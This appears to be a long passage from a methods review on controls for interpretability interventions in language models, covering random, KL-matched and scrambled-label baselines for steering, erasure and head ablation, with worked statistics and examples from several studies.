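Raj tested length-matched and KL-matched controls on the same steering vectors. The vectors targeted seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj limited the estimated loss on three general benchmarks to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For each behaviour and direction of change, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within each limit, which produced 109 distinct settings.

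Raj compared each setting with 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

- Random vectors with the same length as the steering vector.
- Vectors built from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, then rescaled to the same length.
- Random vectors adjusted to cause the same KL divergence, within 10%, on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours.

On new examples, the steering vectors moved the probability of the behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The controls' averages were close to zero. The table pools Raj's results for the four models.

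| Control | Average shift under the control | Settings in which steering exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Swapped labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they appear, because a random vector is about as likely to increase sycophancy as to reduce it. The average would be near zero even if every random vector had a large effect. The percentiles avoid this problem because they show how often the steering vector did better than nearly all of its controls. Another random vector would exceed the 97.5th percentile of 20 others less than a tenth of the time, so even 79 out of 109 is far more than chance would produce. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because each setting had only 20 controls of each kind.

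Matching controls on KL divergence instead of length reduced the number of apparent successes from 105 to 92, so some of them depended on the measure used for matching. KL matching succeeded for 94.7% of attempted controls overall but only 82% in Mistral 7B, so that model's comparison is less complete. Vectors with swapped labels are a harder test partly because they can still point largely along the original vector, as Luo and colleagues measured.

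Raj's comparison with the controls concerns behaviour. Its matching procedures also apply to performance loss, but its finding that the controls' effects average near zero does not. Random damage shifts behaviour in both directions, so the effects cancel out on average, but it mostly lowers accuracy. A random vector with no average effect on sycophancy may therefore still make the model worse at predicting text.

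Raj also measured performance directly, using the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction chosen under the 3-point limit. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model predicts words less well, increased by an average of 6.63%. Settings with a larger relative size η tended to have larger increases in language-modelling loss, with a rank correlation of 0.819 overall and 0.562 to 0.908 within single models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, and the correlation with η was 0.572. That test used only 64 questions, and in 42 of the 56 cases the confidence interval for the change included zero.

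Given the correlation of 0.819, a performance comparison between vectors of different relative sizes is likely to be unfair. The correlation does not show that the losses were generic, because all 56 settings used learned steering vectors. Raj also chose the sizes according to how much each behaviour moved and how well each model's benchmark scores held up, rather than at random.

### Dose-response curves

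A comparison at one perturbation size can miss differences that appear at another. A dose-response curve can reveal them because it shows the outcome across many sizes of the same intervention. For example, in Elazar and colleagues' round-by-round plot for dependency labels, INLP differed from random removal in early rounds but no longer did by the last round.

Lee and Heimersheim increased the length of their perturbations from 0 to 101 at layer 6 of GPT-2-small, where two real representations are on average about 82 apart. The KL curves typically began with a plateau, where the output barely changed, and then rose roughly in a straight line. On the plateau, a harmful direction can look like a harmless one. The curve for the errors of one type of autoencoder, trained to preserve the model's output, stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Testing only a length of 30 would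 therefore lead to a very different conclusion from testing only a length of 80.

The plateau seems to depend on starting from a representation the model could have produced. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial representations from autoencoder features and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. A targeted intervention that moves a representation out of its normal range may therefore make the model more sensitive to further disturbance.

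Steering has a natural dose in α. For erasure, a researcher can subtract only a fraction λ of the direction:

h' = h − λ(w·h)w

The erasure goes from none at λ = 0 to complete at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 the property is weaker but still present, since a new linear probe could recover it by doubling its weight along w. Later layers cannot adjust this way because their weights are fixed. If they use the property, the loss should grow as λ approaches 1, and faster than under a control with the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts at each step.

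The shape of the curve also helps explain why steering can clearly change behaviour while doing little damage. For small α, the shift in behaviour is proportional to α, while the average performance loss on ordinary text is roughly proportional to α², provided that no constant shift would improve the trained model's predictions. Halving α then halves the behavioural effect but cuts the performance loss to a quarter. A small α helps less when the effect being studied is itself a performance loss, because the damage from losing the property and the generic damage may both shrink with α².

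### Could matching remove the effect under study?

Matching on output disruption treats the disruption as a nuisance, but it may be part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. If a model relies on a property, removing that property should disrupt the model's output. A control adjusted to cause the same disruption may then cancel part of the effect.

Matching a control to an intervention by KL divergence can remove any difference in loss between them. Suppose that a model's probabilities p exactly match how often each word follows in real text, and that an intervention changes them to q. The loss on word v rises by log p(v) − log q(v), and the average of these rises is the KL divergence. Any two interventions with equal KL divergence on this text therefore raise the loss equally, whatever they remove. A control matched on the test text would make every property look irrelevant.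 Real models are not perfectly calibrated, but the better calibrated they are, the less such a comparison can detect.

This is why Raj and Luo and colleagues match on prompts unrelated to the behaviour they test. In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues steer verb forms, such as "run" towards "runs", and instead leave the affected verbs out when they calculate the KL divergence. They also reverse the match by equalising the change in verb form and comparing the disturbance to all other words. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a standard steering vector like Raj's caused a median of 2.2 times as much off-target divergence as their method. The experiment doesn't measure lost accuracy, but unlike a single KL figure, it separates the intended change from changes to the rest of the output.

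Neither solution works well for a property such as part of speech, which matters in almost every sentence and affects almost every word. Suppose that erasing it raises the loss by 0.4 on all text, 0.3 from the missing property and 0.1 from generic damage. A random control matched on KL divergence would also raise the loss by about 0.4, so subtracting it would give an estimate of about 0 for the property's effect. If a length-matched control raised the loss by only 0.02, the estimate would be 0.38. The true effect, 0.3, lies between the two estimates. This holds whenever the length-matched control does no more generic damage than the erasure and the KL-matched control does at least as much as the erasure.

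If an effect persists under both controls, the size of the disturbance is unlikely to explain it, but other information removed along with the property still could. If the effect persists only under the length-matched control, either the model uses the property or it is unusually sensitive to changes along the erased directions for some other reason.

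## Are random directions a fair comparison?

Matching a control to the targeted intervention on length or KL divergence fixes its size but not its direction. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the target direction and to any other single direction the model might use. If the targeted intervention has a larger effect than a random one of the same size, then its direction matters. The effect may still come from something other than the target property, because a direction learned from data usually carries other information too.

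### Why a random direction misses the target

On average, a random direction in d dimensions accounts for 1/d of any vector's squared length, as with the random erasures in BERT. For a target direction of length one, this share is the squared cosine between the two directions, so the cosine's typical size is 1/√d.

The cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.04 in BERT and 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions. A cosine of 0.5 in Qwen3-14B would be about 36 times the typical size, so no realistic number of random draws would produce one.

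This reasoning covers single directions. Projecting out 41 random directions in BERT removes only about 5% of the target direction's squared length and leaves the property almost intact, but projecting out 738, as Elazar and colleagues did for dependency labels, removes 96% of that squared length. Random removal can therefore be too easy a control to beat when few directions are removed and almost impossible to beat when many are.

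### Three kinds of control at the same KL divergence

Luo and colleagues measured how much the choice of control matters. They built a steering vector against sycophancy by averaging the differences between paired examples, and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 forced-choice questions, the logits moved an average of 4.23 towards the answer that the vector should favour. This measures a change in behaviour rather than a loss of accuracy.

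They compared it with 960 control vectors, all adjusted to cause the same KL divergence on neutral prompts as the steering vector did. There were 320 of each kind:

- Random directions, which preserve nothing about the model or the data.
- Random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions, which scramble the labels as Raj's swapped-label control did, by reversing each pair's difference with a probability of one half before averaging.

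| Control | 95th percentile of its effects | Draws that reached 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Typical cosine with the steering vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, and the average effect passed against the first two kinds of control but failed against the third. A researcher who had used only random directions would have reported a clear success.

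The p-values come from counting. Suppose that the steering vector were just another member of a control family. Among the B controls and the steering vector itself, it would then be equally likely to take any rank from first to last. If k controls match or exceed it, the chance of a rank at least that high is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 320 draws, p is 1/321 (0.0031) if there are no exceedances and 5/321 (0.0156) if there are four. The formula never gives zero, which is right because a finite number of draws cannot show that an exceedance is impossible.

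Testing against three families makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The Holm correction compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raising any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Here the smallest becomes 3 × 1/321 = 0.0093. The next would be 2 × 1/321 = 0.0062, so it is raised to 0.0093. The largest stays at 0.0156. The vector failed narrowly. With two exceedances instead of four, the third family's p-value would have been 3/321, and the vector would have passed.

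The number of random draws limits how small a p-value such a test can produce. An earlier screen used 100 draws per family, so the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or 0.030. This was above the screen's threshold, so no vector could have passed, however strong its effect. Raj used 20 controls of each kind, so an uncorrected p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048.

The complete test's second requirement concerned the questions where steering worked worst. Luo and colleagues ranked the 128 individual shifts and took the seventh lowest, at roughly the fifth percentile. It was −1.5, so steering pushed a few questions clearly the wrong way. The vector failed this part of the test against all three families. Its p-value against random directions was 0.969, which means that 310 of the 320 random vectors did at least as well on this measure, although none had as large an average effect.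 Nobody has established how easily a good vector would pass this part, so Luo and colleagues treat the result as a failure to demonstrate specificity, not as evidence that the vector lacks it.

### What random directions did on their own

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26% of the steering vector's, so an arbitrary disturbance tended to move this model's answers to these questions in the desired direction. In Raj's experiments, the average effects of random directions were close to zero.

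The average random effect of 1.12 was a poor estimate of the generic part of the targeted vector's effect. Subtracting it from the targeted effect of 4.23 leaves 3.11 to attribute to the vector's direction. If that split were right, reversing the vector would have flipped only the directional part and given 1.12 − 3.11, or about −2.0. The measured effect was −3.90. By the same arithmetic, effects of 4.23 and −3.90 imply a generic effect of only 0.17 for this vector. The random vectors had to be longer to reach the same KL divergence, which may explain the difference.

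The experiment also shows that a vector can beat random directions even when it is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Luo and colleagues constructed vectors with a known cosine to that direction. At a cosine of 0.07, the average effect was 2.92, compared with 2.78 for the best of the 320 random directions.

### Why scrambling the labels did not remove the target

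Four sign-randomised vectors beat the steering vector, and all four closely resembled it, with cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93. Scrambling the labels should have removed whatever they had in common, but much of it remained, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose each pair's difference has a shared part of length 3, the same for every pair, and an individual part of length 4, perpendicular to the shared part and to the other pairs' individual parts. Averaging 100 pairs keeps the shared part at 3 and shrinks the individual parts to 4/√100 = 0.4. If the differences are randomly reversed before averaging, the shared parts mostly cancel, typically leaving 3/√100 = 0.3, while the individual parts still come to 0.4. The scrambled vector therefore has a length of about 0.5, a sixth of the original. The researcher then lengthens it to match the original, which enlarges the surviving shared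 part in proportion, so its cosine with the shared direction is still typically 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The general derivation follows the same steps. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, u the direction of the ordinary average, and εᵢ a random sign. The scrambled vector is

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢ(dᵢ·u). The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, and the typical size of this component is the root mean square (rms) of dᵢ·u divided by √n. By the same argument, the typical length of v is the rms of ‖dᵢ‖ divided by √n. The cosine is the ratio of the two, so √n cancels:

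A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Luo and colleagues call A an alignment diagnostic. It is large when the individual differences mostly point the same way, and collecting more pairs does not reduce it. For their steering vector, A was 0.61, and the measured typical cosine was 0.58. They also simulated 4,000 scrambled vectors for each of 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer from two related series of Qwen models. The typical cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with A was 0.979. The approximation assumes that the scrambled vectors have similar lengths, so it gets worse when the pairs' differences vary greatly in size.

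A good steering vector comes from pairs whose two sides differ in a consistent way. But the more consistent that difference is, the more the scrambled controls resemble the vector they are supposed to test.

Luo and colleagues stress that this resemblance does not make the p-value invalid. The test's hypothesis is that the labels are arbitrary, so each pair was equally likely to be labelled the other way round. Under that hypothesis, some random labellings agree with the real one by chance, and their strong effects belong in the comparison. The p-value is valid if the pairs are interchangeable in this way. But the resemblance does affect what the test can distinguish, because the steering vector must have a stronger effect than near-copies of itself, which is much harder than having a stronger effect than vectors that lack the property. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing A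 and the distribution of cosines with the p-value.

Near-copies were also hard to beat because partial resemblance was enough for most of the effect. This table pools all 960 controls:

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

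Matching on KL divergence may explain part of this pattern. Suppose the output is ten times as sensitive, in the Fisher matrix F, along the steering vector as along other directions. A control with a cosine of 0.3 then causes much less divergence than a steering vector of the same length, so the researcher has to lengthen the control to match. By the formula for matched interventions, the ratio of the control's effect to the steering vector's is 0.3/√(0.09 × 10 + 0.91) divided by 1/√10, or 71%. At equal lengths, it would be 30%. The calculation ignores the generic push, which gave 29% at a cosine of zero, so the close agreement with the observed 73% is partly luck. The pooled families also differ in more than their cosines, and the data come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

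Failing the test would reveal little about a vector if no vector could pass, so Luo and colleagues ran the complete test on vectors with more predictable effects, with 999 draws per family and 512 test items. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic text passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In these runs, the scrambled controls reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, which cancels any part that all the pairs share equally. However, none of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed the labels to be slightly less than interchangeable.

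### What no scrambling of labels can separate

In the pairs used to compute the sycophancy vector, the favoured answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Reversing a pair swaps these words along with the intended property, so no scrambled control can show whether the vector represents honesty or saying "No".

Luo and colleagues tested the steering vectors for two models on 64 facts, each in two prompts. The user asserts something false in one prompt and is right in the other. They scored each model in two ways, giving four cases. In all four, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model disagree with the user whatever the facts. In the fourth, the score rose without a gain in accuracy. When the user was wrong, Qwen3-14B answered 79.7% of questions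 correctly before steering and 78.1% after.

The geometry of these controls also applies to performance loss, but their effect sizes do not. Erasing a control direction whose cosine with the target is ρ removes a fraction ρ² of the squared length along the target. That fraction is 0.02% for a random direction in Qwen3-14B and about a third for a sign-randomised direction with a cosine of 0.58. Even in the second case, a probe could still read the property from what remains. A scrambled erasure would therefore be easier to beat than a scrambled steering vector, which can be lengthened to make up for partial alignment.

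### Matching units by depth and activity

When an intervention removes individual units, the control can copy more of their characteristics. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, did this for a performance loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. Zhou selected 256 units in the MLP blocks that responded to frightening scenes and set them to zero. The share of frightening images that the model recognised fell by 0.129, or nine of the 70 test images. There were four kinds of control, with 20 draws of each:

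- An equal number of random units, to test whether removing that many is enough.
- Random units with the same number in each layer, to test whether depth is enough.
- Units in the same layers whose average activation was within 10% of the target's where possible, to test whether the amount of activation removed is enough.
- Units chosen by repeating the entire selection on scrambled labels, to test whether the procedure finds damaging units even when there is nothing to find.

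None of the four controls reproduced the loss. Their average effects were near zero, and the effects of the first three rarely exceeded one or two images. The scrambled selection had the widest range, with an upper limit of about 0.05. As in the sycophancy experiment, the control that kept the researcher's procedure came closest to the targeted effect, but here it remained well below that effect.

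Each comparison reached the lowest p-value that 20 draws allow, 0.048. Zhou also pooled all 80 draws and obtained 0.012. That figure is hard to interpret because the four families represent different hypotheses, and the draws for the hypotheses that are easy to reject outnumber those for the hard one.

In a second experiment on the same model, Zhou steered it with a fear direction while it judged photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes. The share of unsafe buildings that it flagged rose from 27% to 76%, compared with a rise of about 5 percentage points under one random vector of equal length. But the model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from the rest, measured by d′, fell by 0.49 with the fear direction and by 0.60 with the random one. This suggests that the large increase in flagging depended on the direction, while the loss of discrimination was generic damage from steering. Both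 comparisons are imprecise because the experiment used only one random vector and few buildings.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, compared selected features of a sparse autoencoder with random features matched for how often and how strongly they are active. They steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and counted the responses in which it restarted and improved its answer. Setting the 26 selected features to zero reduced the rate of such responses from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting the matched random features to zero gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. The matching matters because a randomly chosen feature is usually inactive, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The outcome is again a behaviour, but the same problem would arise in a test of accuracy.

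Editing the same number of random dimensions as a control can rule out one explanation for an effect and leave another. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the stored state within 16 dimensions. The model computed its next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits to the same number of random dimensions, or of dimensions perpendicular to the chosen ones, succeeded in about 2%. These controls rule out the number of dimensions as the cause, but the edit might still have pushed the model towards a fixed answer. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, and the model's answer usually changed to match the new move.

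In tests on ordinary language tasks, Llama responded selectively to the steering vector built for its task, translating English to Spanish. Qwen, which had to put verbs into the past tense, also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. Comparing the vectors only with random directions would not have revealed this difference between the models.

### Activations from another input

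Patching allows a control that is closer to the model's normal operation, because the replacement can come from a real input. In *ROUTEVERIFY*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested nine mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The models had to judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. The test used 290 pairs of solutions. Both solutions in a pair were for the same problem and were identical up to the step in question, which was correct in one and wrong in the other.

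Du and colleagues replaced the experts' combined output for the step's last token, in every layer that has experts, with the output from the paired solution. They measured the result by the lead of "incorrect" over "correct" in average log-probability per token, and calculated

T = ½ (rise in the lead for the correct step − rise in the lead for the wrong step)

A rise in this lead for the correct step, or a fall for the wrong step, is a loss for the right answer. T is the average loss in the right answer's lead, so it measures performance loss directly. T is positive if the replacement carries information about correctness, but also if it only destroys the model's evidence. Suppose the leads are −1 for the correct step and +1 for the wrong one, and the replacement moves both to zero. Then T = ½(1 + 1) = 1, although neither answer is now ahead for either step.

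One control moved each activation by the same distance in a random direction. The other used the output from a solution to a different problem, matched as closely as possible for the type and position of its error. In all nine models, T was positive and exceeded the random control, but the confidence interval for its difference from the matched solution included zero. Random vectors reproduced between 6% and 18% of the average effect, and matched solutions between 81% and 96%. An intervention can therefore have a much larger effect than random vectors without a detectable advantage over a comparable natural activation. The paired and matched solutions may still not be equivalent, since the intervals allow for moderate differences.

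Matched solutions also have a weakness, because they do not equalise the distance moved. When Du and colleagues replaced the router's scores throughout the step instead, the matched solution caused more loss than the paired one in eight of the nine models. This is probably because paired solutions share a problem and all the earlier steps, so their activations start out more alike.

To find out whether correctness itself mattered, Du and colleagues kept the input the same and compared two replacements from another problem, one from a correct step and one from a wrong step. Any disturbance common to both cancels in the difference, which they call D. When they replaced router scores across all layers, D was clearly positive in only one of nine models, although T had exceeded the random control in all nine. They could also decode correctness from the router scores with probes in all eight models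 where they tried it. A researcher who had only the probe results, the performance loss and the random control would have concluded that these models judge a step by what their routers encode about its correctness, but D did not support that conclusion in eight of the nine.

The measure can detect such a dependence. Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer, for the last token only, gave a positive D in eight of the nine models. Nobody has measured D for the experiment on expert outputs across all layers, so the cause of that loss is still unknown.

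### Which explanation each control excludes

If the targeted intervention clearly does more than a control, the result counts against one rival explanation and leaves others standing.

| Control | Explanation it counts against | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any movement of this distance has the same effect | The model is more sensitive along the target direction |
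| Random direction with equal KL divergence | Any equally disruptive change has the same effect | The direction carries other organised information |
| Random mix of the main activation directions | Movement within the most variable part of the space is enough | A correlated feature causes the effect |
| Scrambled labels | The examples and the procedure produce the effect under any labelling | Something that always accompanies the label causes it |
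| Units or features matched by depth, frequency or strength | Removing any equally active units is enough | The units also carry other information the task needs |
| Activation from a matched input | Any comparable natural activation has the same effect | The two replacements differ in size or context |
| Opposite values of the property in the same input | The disturbance is the same whatever the property's value | Wording or content that varies with the property causes the effect |

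Failing to beat a control also means different things for different controls. If an intervention does no more than random directions of the same size, and performance isn't already at its floor, there is little reason to attribute the intervention's effect to the target property. If it fails only against directions derived from scrambled labels, and those directions typically have a cosine of 0.6 with the intervention's own direction, the control may have contained the target property too.

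## What do unrelated tasks and unrelated properties add?

Random directions, scrambled labels and matched inputs all vary the intervention while keeping the task the same, but a researcher can also test the same intervention on an unrelated task. If erasing grammatical number harms a model's ability to name a landmark's city as much as its ability to choose between "is" and "are", the erasure has probably damaged something that both tasks need.

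These invented losses show what each kind of comparison uses:

| Property erased | Loss in choosing "is" or "are" | Loss in naming the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Landmark's country | 0.3 | 1.1 |

- Scoring the same intervention on an unrelated task compares 0.9 with 0.2. The gap counts against damage that hurts every task equally, but the verb task may simply be more fragile.
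- Intervening on an irrelevant property, direction or position and scoring the same task compares 0.9 with 0.3. The gap counts against the idea that erasing anything the model encodes would hurt the verb task as much, but erasing number may be the larger disturbance.
- Doing both uses all four losses.

If each loss were the sum of the property's importance to the task, the damage done by the erasure and the fragility of the task, the last two terms would cancel in (0.9 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 1.1) = 1.5. But damage and fragility may multiply rather than add. Suppose that neither property matters to either task, that erasing number does twice as much damage as erasing country, and that the verb task is three times as fragile as the city task. Erasing number could then cause losses of 6 on the verb task and 2 on the city task, and erasing country losses of 3 and 1. The same calculation gives (6 − 2)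 − (3 − 1) = 2, although neither erasure had a specific effect.

The order of the losses is more reliable. When the loss is damage multiplied by fragility, erasing number causes the larger loss on both tasks. In the table, the erasure that causes the larger loss differs between the tasks.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. If one brain lesion impairs function 1 but not function 2, and another impairs function 2 but not function 1, they infer that the two areas are relatively independent, as *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains. The standard example is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

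The pattern is informative because differences in the amount of damage cannot produce it on their own. If the erasures differed only in how much damage they did, and more damage never helped either task, the more damaging erasure would be at least as bad for both tasks, so the losses could not cross. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves the equivalent result for measures of perception. *Measuring unconscious cognition* gives the example of a hidden image that influences people's responses more and more across conditions while they get worse at identifying it. If both measures could only rise with visual information, a single source of that information could not produce both trends.

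A double dissociation is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial network that read words aloud and found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network relied more on its recurrent connections (those that feed activity back) and less on its feed-forward ones to read them. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent ones hurt concrete words more, although the network had no separate module for either. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes the converse case, a simple electrical system that has modules, though systematic damage need not reveal them. Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot be a general principle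 for uncovering cognitive structure.

Plaut's two types of damage did differ in kind, so the argument against a single scale of damage still holds. But erasing grammatical number might similarly hurt the verb task because the erased directions also carry something else, which the verb task depends on more than the city-name task does.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, where they were the extremes of a bell curve of performance. A researcher who tests hundreds of attention heads and reports the two that dissociate best will probably find an impressive pair by chance. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the heads on one set of examples, test them on another, and compare them with random heads.

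### Five attention heads and two tasks

Huang (2026) followed this procedure with GPT-2-small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* In the copying task, each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, so the right continuation is the fourth. The unrelated task is to add two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang set each of the model's 144 attention heads to zero in turn, measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer on 100 copying prompts, and selected the five heads with the largest falls.

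On 100 new copying prompts, removing one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this average with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set. The average drops were 0.029 and 0.051, and no set reached 0.412 (p = 0.001). The ranking of all 144 heads by effect was also nearly the same on the old and new prompts, with a correlation of 0.974.

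But removing the five heads also hurt arithmetic. Copying lost only 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, so arithmetic lost about 0.273, or two-thirds as much as copying. Among random sets, the same difference averaged 0.011, and nine-tenths of them fell between −0.130 and 0.163 (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed to reporting the result whatever it was. Removing the heads again hurt copying clearly more than either kind of control did, but the difference between the copying and arithmetic losses shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

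Huang concludes that the effect on copying is real but not clearly specific to copying. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a change can affect almost all later computation, so some damage to other tasks is unsurprising. Huang also notes that replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros would have been a useful check.

Removing the random heads did so little damage that it is weak evidence of how generic damage divides between the two tasks. It shows how a loss of 0.03 nats divides, but we need to know how a generic loss of 0.4 nats would divide. A better control would remove enough random heads to cause a loss of 0.27 nats on arithmetic and then measure the loss on copying.

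An intervention can pass this kind of test for specificity. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, intervening on the heads selected by Huang's procedure worsened copying by 0.586 nats and arithmetic by only about 0.094. The difference of 0.492 was larger than the difference for any random set of heads (p = 0.001).

### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2-small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, even when intact. If Huang had measured accuracy, there would have been a floor effect: removing any head would have appeared harmless to arithmetic, because accuracy cannot fall below zero, and any loss on copying would have looked perfectly specific to copying. The copying task had the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, because the intact model got 99.5% right and removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers.

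The size of both effects is easy to calculate for a model that chooses between two words. Suppose that an intervention lowers the right word's lead over the wrong one by 1 logit:

| Probability of the right word before | After | Fall in log-probability | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 98.2% | 0.01 | No, it stays right |
| 62% | 38% | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.00 | No, it stays wrong |

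Accuracy registers only the middle case, while log-probability, which Huang recommends, registers all three. But the same shift in logits changes log-probability a hundred times as much at the floor as near the ceiling, because for small changes, the fall in log-probability is 1 − p times the fall in the lead, where p is the right word's probability.

In Huang's comparison, the intact model's average log-probability was −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. If generic damage lowered the right answer's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other answers combined) by the same small amount on both tasks, its log-probability would fall at least 1.7 times as much on arithmetic as on copying. Subtracting the arithmetic loss from the copying loss therefore makes the copying effect look less specific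 than it would if both were measured in log-odds.

It is also unclear what a loss means when performance is already at the floor. Losing 0.273 nats would lower a probability of 0.06% to about 0.045%. This may only mean that the model has become less likely to answer with a number. It cannot be a loss of arithmetic skill, because the model could not add before the intervention. An unrelated task would be more useful if the intact model often, but not almost always, got it right.

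### Removing the wrong quantity

Huang began the study after finding an error in existing code for removing heads. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2-small layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into one vector z of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix W, and adds Wz to the residual stream. Removing a head means setting its 64 numbers in z to zero. The existing code set 64 numbers in Wz to zero instead, but each number in Wz mixes the outputs of all 12 heads.

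An example with two heads that produce one number each shows the difference. Let z = (2, 5) be their outputs, and let W turn (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), so that Wz = (7, −3). Removing the first head correctly changes z to (0, 5) and the final output to (5, −5). Setting the first number of the final output to zero instead gives (0, −3), which keeps the first head's 2 in −3 = 2 − 5 and loses the second head's 5 from 7 = 2 + 5.

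In GPT-2-small, the heads' effects under the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and no head ranked among the five most important under both. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

The faulty code still produced losses and a ranking, so the fault was not apparent from the results alone. A random control might not have revealed it either, because the control would have used the same code to compare one mixture of heads with other mixtures, and some mixtures matter more than others. Huang instead tests the code directly, checking that the intervention zeroes all of the chosen head's numbers and no others before they are mixed, and that the model's original output returns once the intervention is switched off.

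### Two neighbouring positions

An irrelevant position can serve the same purpose as an irrelevant property. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, arrives at the confidence it states in its answers to trivia questions. They measured stated confidence, not accuracy. They replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which hid the answer from the model and lowered its stated confidence to the lowest category. Then they restored the original representation at a single position and layer.

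At layer 25, restoring the original representation at the line break just after the answer recovered 24.3% of the effect, while restoring it at the next token recovered −1.4%. At both positions, the corrupted representation had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the line break's effect is not an artefact of pushing the model off-distribution.

The match is less close than it looks. Representations of different questions typically have cosines between 0.997 and 1.000 with one another, so cosine barely distinguishes one question from another. For vectors of equal length, a cosine that rounds to 0.999 is consistent with a distance between them of 3.2% to 5.5% of that length. A stronger reason to doubt a generic explanation is that the patch restored the original behaviour, which random damage would be unlikely to do.

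The closest counterpart to a performance loss comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who replaced the representation at each position with an average over other questions. Doing this at the line break disrupted the model's stated confidence, but doing it at the next token did not. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the replacement at the line break had no effect beyond the control, even though restoring the original representation there had recovered confidence. The reasoning text also carried information about confidence, so the model could apparently use that instead. An intervention can therefore cause no loss even when it targets a position that carries the property.

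Probes could read confidence at the neighbouring token too. The line break might contribute the content of the answer rather than the confidence, and the neighbouring token's lack of effect does not rule this out. To separate these possibilities, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the line break's representation with one from another question. When the two questions had similar stated confidence, the change measured the disruption caused by any foreign representation. When one had high confidence and the other low, the stated confidence moved towards that of the source question by more than this disruption could explain.

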